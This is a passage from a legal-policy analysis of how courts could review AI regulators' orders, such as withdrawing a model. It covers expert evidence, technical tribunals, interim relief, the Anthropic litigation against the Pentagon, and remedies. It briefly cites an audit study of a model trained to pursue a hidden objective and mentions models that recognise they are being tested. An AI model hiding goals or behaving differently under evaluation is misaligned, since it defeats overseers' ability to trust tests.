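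*Skidmore v. Swift* (1944) offers a better model. The Supreme Court held that an agency's opinion about the law deserves more weight the more thorough, well-reasoned and consistent it is. Judges could look for similar qualities in an AI evaluation. They might give more weight to a regulator that reported how hard its testers had tried, let outsiders repeat the test and admitted what it could not measure. If a regulator did none of this, American law would still require judges to give it some deference on facts, but they could demand a better explanation.

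The main objection is that a new regulator has no track record, and its first cases may be the most urgent. It could build one by testing its evaluators on models with known flaws. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

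Four teams and one model are too few to give a reliable success rate, and a flaw that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arises on its own. But a regulator could repeat the exercise with 20 flawed models and 20 sound ones. If its evaluators found 17 of the flaws and raised two false alarms, a judge with no technical training would have a rough idea of how far to trust them.

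## Ways to bring expertise into the review

A judge who doesn't understand an AI evaluation can appoint an expert for the case, usually without any change in the law. Legislators can go further by having engineers sit with judges, or by creating a board or tribunal whose members understand AI evaluations. These larger changes allow a closer review, but they require more people who know frontier models well and don't depend on the companies that build them.

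### Experts for ordinary courts

Under Rule 706 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge can appoint her own expert, whom both sides may cross-examine and usually have to pay. Judges seldom do so. For *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), Cecil and Willging surveyed federal trial judges and found that only 86 of the 431 who replied had appointed one, 45 of them just once. Yet 87% of the judges who gave an opinion thought such an expert could help in some cases.

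When the researchers asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare, 50 said that few cases needed one, and 39 mentioned respect for the adversarial system, in which each side finds its own evidence. Some said it was hard to find a neutral person or to notice the need before the trial began. Two decades later, Sidak (2013), an economist whom Judge Richard Posner had appointed in a patent case, still called the option "rarely employed".

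Appointed experts seem to have great influence. In Cecil and Willging's survey, judges described the outcomes of 58 cases, and 51 of them matched the expert's advice. This doesn't prove the experts decided the cases, since a good expert will often agree with the stronger side, and 21 of the 51 judges volunteered that other evidence had mattered too. Juries can disagree with the expert, as one did in a patent case that the law firm Finnegan describes. But one judge in the survey said "to appoint an expert is to decide the case", which is worrying if the expert is wrong.

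One case in the survey shows how an appointed expert could help with AI. Leading scientists disagreed bitterly about whether the site of a planned school for disabled children lay on a seismic fault. The school's builders had refused the opponents access for tests that might have proved the danger. The judge could have ruled that the opponents had failed to prove their case, but he instead reopened it after the trial and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The tests ruled out the danger, and the judge let construction go ahead. In a dispute over a model that completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks, an expert could run each task 50 times with the filters and 50 times without them, so the judge would not have to choose between two interpretations of a single run.

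US judicial review rarely allows new tests, because the court normally judges an order on the administrative record. Rule 706 would be more useful where the government has to prove its case to a judge, as under Anthropic's draft bill. The EU courts can commission expert reports even when they review a Commission decision, though they rarely do. In the *Wood Pulp* case, the Commission had accused dozens of producers of fixing prices, largely because they announced similar prices at similar times. The Court of Justice's experts found that normal market behaviour was a more plausible explanation, and the Court annulled most of the decision in 1993.

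A **technical adviser** explains the evidence to the judge in private and doesn't testify. In *Reilly v. United States* (1988), an appeals court allowed a judge to consult an economist when calculating damages for a brain-damaged child. An adviser suits judicial review because explaining the record adds no evidence to it. But the parties may never hear the advice and so have no chance to correct it. A judge could avoid this by giving them a written summary and a few days to respond.

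Judges can also give an outsider too much power. In 1997, the judge in a case against Microsoft appointed the law professor Lawrence Lessig as a "special master" to hear evidence and propose findings. Microsoft accused Lessig of bias, citing among other things an email he had written to someone at its rival Netscape. An appeals court cancelled the appointment the next year because the judge had delegated too much of his job.

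Judges can also learn more from the parties' own experts by **questioning them together**, a method that Australian courts developed and English courts formally adopted in 2013. The experts first meet without the lawyers and write down what they agree and disagree about. The judge then leads a discussion with them in court, where they may also question each other. In the hacking dispute, they might quickly agree on how many attempts the testers allowed and what tools the model had, so the judge would only have to decide how often real attackers get around the filters.

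Judges who have tried the method mostly like it, and it often saves time. There is much less evidence that it makes their decisions more accurate, and a confident speaker may do better in a discussion than a careful one. The method helps only if both sides have experts. A citizens' group that can't afford one would gain more from an expert appointed by the court, provided the group didn't have to pay half the expert's fee.

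### Evidence that one side may not see

An AI case may involve the developer's secrets, such as model weights, and the regulator's secrets, such as its test questions. It may also involve instructions for making a weapon, which should not be read out in open court.

Model weights are the easiest of these to protect, because a judge rarely needs to see them. An expert can run agreed tests on the developer's own secure computers and report the results. Courts often restrict confidential documents to a "confidentiality ring" of named outside lawyers and experts, much like the one in the Commission's rules on access to the file.

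A developer has a harder time defending itself against tests that neither its staff nor its chosen experts may read. The United Kingdom introduced closed hearings for such evidence in deportation cases in 1997 and extended them to most civil cases in 2013. In these hearings, a security-cleared lawyer called a **special advocate** stands in for the absent party. After reading the evidence, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that party unless the court gives permission.

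Special advocates can point out contradictions in the government's documents, but they can't ask the party for an innocent explanation. They have also complained for years that in practice they can't call their own experts. That would be a serious weakness in an AI case, because a lawyer might never notice that a hacking task accidentally contains the password, which an engineer might spot within minutes. A fair procedure would give the advocate a security-cleared technical expert who doesn't work for the regulator.

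The European Court of Human Rights held in *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009) that people detained as terrorism suspects must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates effectively. But in *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance was not entitled to that much information. A company that loses a product would probably also be entitled to less than a detained suspect.

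Even so, a regulator could usually give a developer a useful summary. Suppose a model correctly explained seven of 20 steps in making a nerve agent. The regulator could disclose the score, the number of attempts, the tools the model had, and which safeguards the testers had switched off. These details would not help anyone make the agent, but they would let the developer argue that the test was unrealistic.

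American companies have less protection, because judges generally read classified evidence in such cases without an advocate to argue the company's side. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence behind an order to sell its wind farms near a navy site, but did not extend that right to the classified evidence.

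A citizen who sues because a regulator was too lenient might have to leave the courtroom when the evidence of danger is presented. A court could let outside scientists look for mistakes later by ordering the regulator to publish its test questions once it stops using them, except any that would help someone make a weapon.

### Judges who sit with engineers

Some countries have courts or tribunals in which lawyers and technical experts decide cases together.

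| Body | Usual members | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards | A lawyer and two technical members | Decide disputes over nuclear licences, subject to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Swedish land and environment courts | A legal judge, a technical judge and two part-time members with relevant experience | Grant permits for some large projects and hear appeals on the merits |
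| UK Competition Appeal Tribunal | A judge or senior lawyer and two members, often economists | Hears merits appeals or conducts judicial review, depending on the law |

Technical members can question the parties' experts directly and notice when an answer makes no sense. They can also work with calculations that most courts would find daunting. In 2003, a US licensing board considered whether a fighter jet might crash into a planned nuclear waste store in Skull Valley, Utah. It put the chance at more than four in a million a year, above the limit of one in a million, and refused to approve the store. The company then argued that most crashes would not break open a waste container. In 2005, the board accepted by two votes to one that the chance of a crash breaking one open was below the limit. The commission issued a licence, but political opposition kept the company from building the store.

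An AI tribunal could work the same way, first estimating how often a model can complete an attack and then how often an attacker would get that far in practice. But the nuclear board had decades of records on flights and crashes, and nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted attacks.

Critics of nuclear power have long objected that the boards belong to the commission whose licensing they examine. The boards have very rarely refused a plant permission to operate. One refused the Byron plant in Illinois in January 1984 over poor quality control, but an appeal board sent the case back and the plant got its licence that autumn. The low refusal rate doesn't prove bias, since the commission's staff usually fix problems before a hearing, but it would not reassure someone who already distrusted the commission.

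Swedish technical judges are members of the courts, and one of these courts has openly disagreed with the country's nuclear regulator. The regulator supported a plan to bury nuclear waste in copper containers, but in January 2018 the land and environment court in Nacka advised the government not to approve it without more evidence that the copper would resist corrosion. The government asked for further information and approved the plan in 2022. Nobody will know for a very long time who was right about the copper, but the court made officials and the waste company address a specific technical doubt that judges without scientific training might have missed.

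The British tribunal's expertise doesn't guarantee speed. In 2016, the Competition and Markets Authority fined Pfizer and the drug company Flynn about £90 million over the price of an epilepsy medicine. The tribunal rejected the authority's reasoning in 2018, and the authority issued a new decision in 2022 with fines of about £70 million. In 2024 the tribunal found errors in that decision too, but it decided the case itself and imposed nearly the same fines. Sending the case back to the authority again might have added several more years.

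A technical judge on a mixed bench may rely on private knowledge that the parties never get to challenge. She should tell them about it during the hearing, so that their experts can respond. Her knowledge may also be out of date. A chemist who left the laboratory ten years ago can still follow most disputes about pollution, but an engineer who left AI research in 2022 has never worked with a modern agent. Part-time members who continue their research would know more, but they would be more likely to have ties to the companies.

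### Expert appeal boards and the *Aquind* case

Several EU agencies have a board of appeal, which is part of the agency but decides independently and includes technical experts. A company must normally appeal to the board before going to court. In *ACER v Aquind* (2023), a case about an electricity cable, the Court of Justice decided how closely such a board must review the agency's decisions.

Aquind, a British company, wanted to build a cable between England and France and applied in 2017 for an exemption from EU electricity rules. The two national regulators couldn't agree, so the decision passed to ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators. ACER refused in June 2018 because it did not think the project was too risky to attract investment without an exemption. Aquind appealed to ACER's board, which took two months to reject the appeal. The board reviewed the technical and economic questions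 only for manifest errors, as an EU court would.

The General Court annulled the board's decision in 2020, and the Court of Justice agreed in March 2023. In its summary of the case, the Court of Justice of the European Union gives two main reasons. First, the board's members had experience in the energy sector, so they could review ACER's technical assessments in full. Second, if the board looked only for clear errors and the EU courts then did the same, nobody would check the assessments properly. The Court called this a "limited review of a limited review" and held that it did not give companies effective judicial protection. The General Court treated the point as settled in an order finding a Polish gas company's action against ACER "manifestly well-founded" (General Court, 2023).

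Aquind itself gained nothing. According to General Court (2025), the judgment on its claim for damages, Aquind returned to the board in February 2021. That June, the board held that it could no longer decide the case, because after Brexit the exemption rules did not apply to new cables between Britain and the EU. Aquind sought compensation for lost profits, which it put at more than £130 million a year from transmission alone. MLex (2025) reports that the General Court dismissed this claim in June 2025 and that Aquind appealed in August. Aquind spent more than four years establishing that it had been entitled in 2018 to an expert review, which could have taken a few months.

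Boards can also have weak powers. Under the rules in force in 2018, quoted in Campos Sánchez-Bordona's *Opinion of Advocate General* on the case (2022), ACER's board could make the agency's decision itself or send the case back with binding instructions. Since 2019, the board has only been able to confirm a decision or send it back. A full review helps a company less if the agency then has to decide the case again.

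The EU AI Office has no board of appeal. If officials had tested a model without its filters, such a board would have to decide for itself whether that was the right test and what the result showed, rather than only check for an obvious mistake. Depending on the board's rules, a provider could also submit new evidence more easily than it could in court. The General Court would then review the board's decision for manifest errors, and the Court of Justice would hear a further appeal only if the case raised an important point of law.

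Setting up such a board would be difficult because the AI Office is part of the Commission (OECD, *EU AI Office*, 2026), not a separate agency. The Court of Justice of the European Union explains in a summary of another case that companies may ask the courts to annul only the decisions of ACER's board, not those of ACER itself. The treaty clause behind this rule covers the EU's "bodies, offices and agencies" but does not mention the Commission. EU legislators therefore probably can't make a provider wait for an internal board before it sues over a Commission decision. If the board were optional, the treaties' two-month deadline for suing would keep running, so most providers would sue anyway.

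The EU could instead turn the AI Office into an agency. While Parliament was negotiating the AI Act, its two lead members proposed an independent office "a little short of" an agency, according to PYMNTS. But EU law limits how much discretion an agency may have, and withdrawing a model requires a lot of discretion. It would be simpler to let an expert board examine the preliminary findings before the Commission decides. The Commission would have to publish the board's opinion and give reasons for any disagreement, and a court could review those reasons. This would need only ordinary legislation, and a provider would get an independent technical opinion before losing its product.

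The AI Act's scientific panel could supply some of the members. It has 60 independent experts, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). But the panel also advises the AI Office and can warn it about dangerous models, so any member who had worked on a case would have to stay out of any appeal in that case.

### The science court and proposals for an AI court

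The boldest idea is a separate court for scientific disputes. The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed one in 1967, and a presidential advisory group developed the plan in 1976. Scientists on each side of a controversy would present their evidence and cross-examine each other. The judges would be respected scientists from neighbouring fields, who could follow the argument but had not already taken a side. They would publish their findings of fact and leave policy to politicians.

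Government officials and scientific organisations discussed the plan seriously, but nobody set up a permanent court. Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values neatly, since choosing which facts to examine already involves a judgment about what matters. They also feared that an official verdict would discourage research by scientists on the losing side. The first problem arose in Minnesota in 1977, when the governor offered farmers protesting against a high-voltage power line a science court on its health effects. The attempt collapsed, partly because the farmers also wanted to debate whether the line was necessary.

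The Food and Drug Administration tried something similar with the sweetener aspartame. In 1980, three outside scientists held a hearing and advised against approval until further studies had shown whether it caused brain tumours in rats. A new head of the agency approved it the next year anyway. Large studies since have not found that it causes brain tumours in people, so he may well have been right. But a science court achieves little if officials can ignore its findings, and making those findings binding would leave its judges making policy after all.

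A science court might work better for AI than for power lines, because the parties can often settle a factual dispute by running the model again. Judges could ask both sides to agree on a test in advance, and could then watch the test and publish the score. But a test could not settle whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack is acceptable.

The most developed recent proposal for an AI tribunal comes from a US magistrate judge in Colorado. Dominguez Braswell (2025), in *Law at the speed of innovation*, argues that general courts are too slow and can't study every new technology in detail. She suggests several possible designs without choosing one:

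- a tribunal for disputes between a regulator and companies, modelled on the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears employers' challenges to workplace safety citations
- a tribunal for private disputes, if both sides agree to use it
- a panel that gives ordinary courts non-binding answers to technical questions

The panel would be the easiest to set up, because judges would keep the power to decide. The workplace commission is a less encouraging model. It needs two members to decide a case, and from April 2023 it had fewer than two for more than two years because presidents and the Senate had not filled the vacancies. Companies might also argue under *Jarkesy* that such a tribunal can't fine them without a jury, although the Supreme Court allowed this commission's fines in 1977.

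Private arbitration already uses the consent model. In June 2024 JAMS, an American arbitration company, introduced rules for AI disputes that let the parties choose arbitrators with technical knowledge and keep the case confidential. This may suit a dispute over a software contract, but it would be a poor way to review a safety order, because the public has an interest in the result and would have no part in the hearing.

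A specialised court can also become too close to the industry whose cases it hears. The US Commerce Court, which Congress created in 1910 to review decisions about railways, soon gained a reputation for favouring the railway companies. The Senate removed one of the court's judges, Robert Archbald, for seeking business deals with companies that had cases before him, and Congress abolished the court in 1913. An AI court would be at greater risk, because it might hear only two or three cases a year, nearly all from the same few developers. Adding technical members to an existing court with other work would reduce this risk and keep the judges busy.

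### Finding independent experts

All these options depend on people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the developers, as Fortune (2026) points out in an article on the FRONTIER Act. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examines 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and tests. Of the 519 evaluations it could trace, 68% were the developers' own, leaving an average of about two outside evaluations per card. Some outside evaluators also received money from the developers whose models they helped to test.

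Former employees may have a financial interest too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that many experts own shares in AI companies, and that excluding all of them might leave too few to do the work. They recommend safeguards against conflicts of interest. An expert who owns $2 million of a developer's shares gains or loses $100,000 if a court ruling moves the price by 5%. That may be more than the court pays her. Shares in a competitor give her the opposite incentive.

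Small evaluation groups have a similar problem even if their staff own no shares. Tech Policy Press warns that many could become financially dependent on the companies they assess. A group that expects future work from a developer has a reason not to embarrass that developer in court. Groups funded by donations avoid this problem, but a developer will object if the donors are known for campaigning against advanced AI.

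Government experts are independent of the companies but not of the government. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that US executive agencies have no incentive to look for hidden behaviour in AI models that favours the executive. It adds that the agencies' evaluations are classified, so outsiders can't easily check them. A court that borrowed an official to help it review another official's order would face the same objection.

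A conflict of interest can damage confidence in a report even when the report is right. In 1996, a federal judge appointed four scientists to examine whether silicone breast implants caused disease. They found no good evidence that the implants did. It then emerged that one of them had had financial dealings with a manufacturer while serving on the panel. The judge refused to disqualify him. In 1999, an Institute of Medicine committee independently reached much the same conclusion as the panel, but the scientist's dealings had given the women who sued good reason to distrust the panel.

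Courts can reduce the problem by asking less specialised experts for help. A statistician can say whether 40 tasks are enough, and an engineer from a power company can say whether a simulated grid is realistic. Neither needs to have worked for an AI developer. Only a few questions, such as whether a model recognised that it was being tested, require someone with experience of frontier models. For those, a court could require the expert to disclose all payments and shares, sell any shares in the developer and its competitors, and refuse work from them for a year or two afterwards. The court could pay the expert from a levy on all developers, so that no single company controlled the fee.

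Permanent bodies would be harder to staff. A tribunal with nine full-time technical members would need a quarter as many specialists as the AI Office's evaluation unit, and would probably recruit some of them from that unit. While these specialists are so scarce, lending them to courts for a few weeks at a time is probably better than creating a new tribunal.

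## What happens while the case runs, and what a court can order

While a court decides whether a regulator was right to withdraw an AI model, the developer bears the risk if the withdrawal order stays in force, and the public bears it if the order is suspended. Courts deal with this through **interim relief**, a temporary order that suspends a decision or protects a party until judgment.

A developer that loses its case can immediately switch off a model running on its own servers, but it can't take back published weights, because anyone with a copy can keep running the model and pass it on. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with selected researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. If a judge suspends a ban on publishing weights for even a day, the developer can publish them that day, and a later judgment for the regulator may come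 too late to protect anyone.

An American judge faced a similar problem in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), when the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Judge Robert Warren blocked the article, reasoning that wrongly banning it would violate free speech but wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear war. Six months later a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case. A ban on publishing one model's weights could likewise become pointless if a rival published an equally capable model.

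### The tests for interim relief

In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a deportation case, the US Supreme Court set out the test for suspending a government decision during judicial review. The judge considers whether the challenger has made a strong showing that it will win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a suspension, whether a suspension would harm others, and where the public interest lies. Judges treat the last two questions as one when the government is the opposing party.

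The test for a preliminary injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it while the case runs, is almost the same. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the navy's use of sonar in training because it could injure whales. The Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, not merely possible, and that even if the groups had shown likely harm, the navy's need for realistic training outweighed it. A citizen who wants a judge to keep a model off the market would therefore struggle even if she had standing, since she could rarely show that the model was likely to hurt her before the case was decided.

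Under EU law, a lawsuit does not automatically suspend the measure it challenges. Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Court suspend a measure in exceptional cases, and Article 279 lets it order other interim measures. The company must show that its case looks well founded at first sight and that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before judgment. If it meets both conditions, the judge may then weigh the competing interests; otherwise, the judge refuses the request.

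ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, failed the second condition. The Commission had designated it a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, which gave it until 6 March 2024 to comply with new duties. ByteDance asked the president of the EU General Court to suspend some of them. It argued that it would have to reveal how TikTok profiles its users, and that limits on combining their data would keep it out of a new market. The president rejected both arguments in the *Order of the President of the General Court* (2024). The detailed description of the profiling would go only to officials with a duty of secrecy, and ByteDance could leave business secrets out of the published overview. The harm from being kept out of a market was hypothetical and financial, and ByteDance had supplied practically no figures. The president did not consider whether the designation was lawful.

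If an AI provider asked a court to suspend a demand for its source code, the court would give the same answer about secrecy. The provider would have a stronger case if it had evidence that the testers' security was weak.

Financial harm normally counts as repairable because the company can sue for damages later, so a provider that had to withdraw a model would need to show that an exception applies. The exceptions cover losses that would threaten the company's survival, substantially affect its market share or be impossible to quantify. A start-up with a single model might meet the first. Google could not, because the judge takes account of the size of the whole group. It would instead have to show that customers who rebuilt their products on a rival's model would not come back.

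Few applicants for interim measures succeed. The General Court disposed of 39 requests in 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court* (2026). The General Court granted one, in a dispute over a public contract, and dismissed 28. The other ten ended without a ruling.

### How two courts weighed the harm to Anthropic

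In March 2026, Anthropic asked courts in San Francisco and Washington to suspend the Pentagon's measures against it. Judge Lin in San Francisco granted an injunction on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused a stay on 8 April.

Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) lists three nearly complete deals, together worth more than $180 million, that collapsed. Anthropic's finance chief expected the company to lose between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars of revenue that year. The government did not dispute that Anthropic could never recover this money from the government, so Lin considered the loss probably irreparable. She also counted the damage to Anthropic's reputation toward irreparable harm, along with the likely violations of its constitutional rights, whether or not the company had stopped speaking out.

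The D.C. Circuit agreed that unrecoverable losses were irreparable but saw nearly all the harm as financial. In its order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay* (2026), the court reasoned that a hearing would be valuable to Anthropic only as a way to keep contracts. The judges also saw signs that the dispute had helped the company, such as Amodei's remark to employees that it was now second in the app store.

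The courts disagreed more about the harm to the government. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), Lin wrote that her injunction "restores the status quo", and it left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. She therefore saw no evidence that it would harm the government, and required only $100 in security from Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit thought a stay would force the military to keep dealing with an "unwanted vendor" in the middle of a war. It weighed that against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". It did not discuss whether a stay could also have left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

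Some of the difference is reasonable, because Lin also had a government-wide ban and a boycott by military contractors before her. But she had first found that Anthropic would probably win, whereas the D.C. Circuit called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and put them off. The order records no dissent, although the panel included Judge Henderson, who later dissented from the final judgment.

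A court that postpones deciding who is right will tend to favour a safety regulator in the meantime, because the regulator can nearly always describe its own interest as public safety and the company's as money. A developer could improve its chances by asking for less than a full suspension of the regulator's decision, such as permission to keep serving hospitals and other vetted customers until judgment.

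### How long the cases took

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. The Washington dates come from the D.C. Circuit docket, and the date of ByteDance's final defeat comes from Agence Europe's *EU General Court rules that TikTok is 'gatekeeper' for purposes of DMA*.

| Case | From filing to the ruling on interim relief | From filing to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in California | 17 days | 171 days |
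| Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit | 30 days | 200 days |
| ByteDance in the General Court | 85 days | 244 days |

Lin delayed her injunction for another week so that the government could ask an appeals court to step in. The 17 days were enough to test a simple technical claim. The government produced its memo about Anthropic's supposed control over Claude on 17 March, and Anthropic answered it within three days. At the hearing on 24 March, the government's lawyer knew of no evidence that the company could change a model without the Pentagon's consent. A dispute about an evaluation would take longer if an expert had to repeat the tests.

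All three cases were unusually fast. The General Court had put ByteDance's case on an expedited track, which it rarely does. In 2025 it received 15 requests for that treatment and granted three. Its judgments that year took an average of 32.5 months in competition cases and about 23 months in the broad category that includes digital regulation. An appeal adds to that, and the average case in the higher court took 16.7 months, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026). In the United States, the government said it would appeal against Lin's judgment, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

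Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 the following February, or about one model every 12 weeks. At that rate, a developer would release two models during a case as short as the one in California and eight during an average digital case in the General Court. Not all customers switch on the day of a release, but few will wait two years for a model to return to the market.

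The regulator's decision may change during the case too. The sensor maker Hesai sued in May 2024 over its listing as a "Chinese military company", and the Pentagon replaced the listing that October and again in June 2026. US courts normally dismiss a case when nothing remains to be decided. Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, explained that this one survived because the old listing might still be damaging Hesai's reputation and the Pentagon might deny it a hearing again. A developer could make the same arguments about an order against an obsolete model. Courts can also hear disputes that would otherwise always end before judgment, and in *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016) the Supreme Court considered two years too short for full review.

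### The cost of a mistake in either direction

An example with invented figures shows how reversibility affects the right interim decision. A regulator orders a developer to withdraw a model, and the case will take six months. If the order is mistaken, enforcing it during that time costs the developer and its customers €300 million. If the order is sound, suspending it leaves a 2% chance of an attack causing €5 billion of damage, an expected cost of €100 million.

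The judge is 60% confident that the order is sound. Suspending a sound order would cost €100 million, so suspension has an expected cost of €60 million. Enforcing an unsound order would cost €300 million, so enforcement has an expected cost of €120 million. She should suspend the order, even though she thinks it is probably sound.

Judge Richard Posner put this comparison into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). For a regulator's order, *p* is the probability that the order is sound, *S* is the harm from suspending a sound order, and *M* is the harm from enforcing a mistaken one. A court should keep the order in force if *p* × *S* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *M*, or equivalently, if *p* is greater than *M* / (*S* + *M*).

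| Situation | *S* | *M* | Confidence needed to keep the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model runs on the developer's servers | €100 million | €300 million | 75% |
| The same, but most customers would return after a win | €100 million | €60 million | 38% |
| The developer is about to publish the weights | €1 billion | €300 million | 23% |

In the third row, nobody can recall the weights, so the danger lasts for five years instead of six months and the expected damage is ten times as large. At 60% confidence, the judge should suspend the first order but keep this one in force.

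A faster case reduces the harm from a wrong interim decision about the first model, whichever way the judge decides. If she gives judgment in six weeks, the harm falls by about three-quarters either way. When the dispute is about publishing weights, speed reduces only the harm from keeping the order, which strengthens the argument for blocking publication until judgment.

The 2% is the weak part of the calculation because nobody can measure such a probability well. If the true figure were 10%, the judge should keep the first order in force too. The legal tests also follow the formula only loosely. American judges can weigh the two losses against each other, but an EU judge who finds that the company's loss is repairable will not weigh them at all.

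### Annulment and remand

Even if the company wins, a US court may leave the order in force while the regulator reconsiders it, which American lawyers call "remand without vacatur". Under the usual test, from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), the court weighs how serious the mistake was and how much disruption annulling the order would cause. In that case, a uranium processor complained that the commission had not properly justified the fees it charged. The D.C. Circuit agreed but left the fees in place, because the commission might well be able to justify them and annulment would have forced it to refund money that it could not collect again.

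Courts often use this remedy when annulment could cause harm outside the dispute. The D.C. Circuit asked for a better explanation of a ruling about an emergency exercise at the Seabrook nuclear plant but did not cancel the plant's licence. According to the NRC, the plant's regulator, the court kept the licence in place because it was unwilling to impose "an immensely disruptive interim status quo". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited a case in which annulling a decision could have led to regional blackouts, but found no comparable danger in Anthropic's case.

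A company can win its case and still gain very little from the remedy. Hesai won in August 2026, more than two and a half years after the Pentagon first listed it, but the court left it on the list while officials arranged a fair procedure. Likewise, if a regulator withdrew an AI model from sale without considering its filters, a court might rule for the developer but keep the model off the market, because it thought the regulator could repair the order with a short explanation and the model was too risky to sell in the meantime.

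A regulator whose order is still in force also has little reason to hurry. Daugirdas, in a law review article on the remedy, quotes a case in which the D.C. Circuit left some environmental exemptions in place but told the agency to reconsider them "without giving preference" to them. If a product lasts only a few months, the court should also set a deadline. Some American judges doubt that the remedy is lawful, because the statute directs courts to "set aside" unlawful decisions.

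EU courts normally annul an unlawful decision, but they can preserve its effects for a time. In *Kadi v Council* (2008), the Court of Justice annulled a freeze on a terrorism suspect's assets because he had been given no chance to respond to the evidence. It kept the freeze in force for up to three months so that he could not move the money while the EU corrected the procedure. The Court could similarly annul a ban on publishing model weights but keep it in force temporarily. It can't tell the Commission exactly what to do next, but the Commission must take whatever steps the judgment requires.

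### Damages

A company that loses sales to an unlawful order will rarely get the money back. In the United States, the main statute on challenging agencies excludes money damages. A separate statute lets people sue the federal government for negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy judgment, as most decisions about how much AI risk to accept would. People can still sue when officials skip a step the law requires, but this helps those harmed by a lax regulator more than it helps companies. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a suit by the family of a child who had caught polio from a vaccine. The family claimed that officials had licensed the vaccine without the test data the law required. Victims of an AI-assisted attack might have a similar claim if a regulator had skipped a compulsory evaluation.

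EU law allows damages if the claimant shows that the institution seriously breached a rule meant to protect people in the claimant's position, and that the breach caused an actual loss. An ordinary mistake in a difficult technical assessment usually isn't serious enough. The General Court received 136 damages actions of all kinds between 2021 and 2025. Large awards against the Commission as a regulator are very rare.

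Schneider Electric claimed about €1.66 billion after the Commission unlawfully blocked its merger with a rival in 2001. The Court of Justice ultimately awarded it only some of the costs of taking part in the reopened merger procedure. UPS claimed about €1.7 billion after the courts annulled the decision that had stopped it from buying TNT. The General Court rejected the claim in 2022 because UPS had not proved that the Commission's procedural mistake caused the loss.

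These results undermine the main reason EU judges give for refusing interim relief, which is that a company doesn't need a suspension because it can claim damages. Other judges then refuse the damages because the mistake was not serious enough or did not clearly cause the loss. American judges are more realistic in treating unrecoverable money as irreparable harm. The EU's reasoning is much stronger for fines, because the Commission has to repay an annulled fine with interest.

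### Automatic suspension, deadlines and expiring orders

Legislators could decide in advance what happens to some orders during a lawsuit. One option is for every lawsuit to suspend the challenged order automatically. Germany does this for many administrative orders, although the authority can insist on immediate enforcement if it gives written reasons. Automatic suspension would suit fines and paperwork requirements, where waiting harms few people. But it would let any developer delay a withdrawal order by suing, however weak its case. If the regulator could insist on immediate enforcement of withdrawal orders, it would probably do so almost every time.

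Deadlines for judgment are more promising, because a quick ruling helps whichever side is right. Courts can move fast when they have to. In January 2025, about a month after TikTok asked it to step in, the US Supreme Court decided the company's challenge to a law requiring the app to be sold or banned. But a deadline would give judges less time to understand an evaluation and outside experts less time to repeat it. A law could require judgment within 60 or 90 days in challenges to orders that remove a model from the market, and leave other disputes to the ordinary timetable. Courts would also need enough staff to meet the deadline without neglecting other cases.

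The third option is an order that takes effect immediately but expires unless a judge confirms it. British food law has worked this way for decades. An inspector who finds an imminent risk to health can close a restaurant on the spot, but the closure lapses unless the local authority applies to a court within three days. If the authority misses that deadline, or the court finds there was no such risk, the authority must compensate the owner.

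This seems the best model for an emergency AI order, because it protects the public immediately and makes the regulator, not the company, go to court. But three days may be enough only to file an application about an AI model, not for a court to decide it. Lin needed 17 days even though the government did not contest most of the technical evidence. An AI order should therefore probably last about three weeks, with one short extension if the judge needs an expert. At that stage, the judge should ask only whether there are reasonable grounds to fear serious harm. If the court is late, a ban on publishing weights should stay in force until it rules.

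Compensation is the hardest part to copy. A council can afford to compensate a restaurant for a week of lost business, but a regulator that risked a €300 million bill might never issue an order. Legislators could cap the amount, or fund it through a levy on all developers rather than from the regulator's budget.
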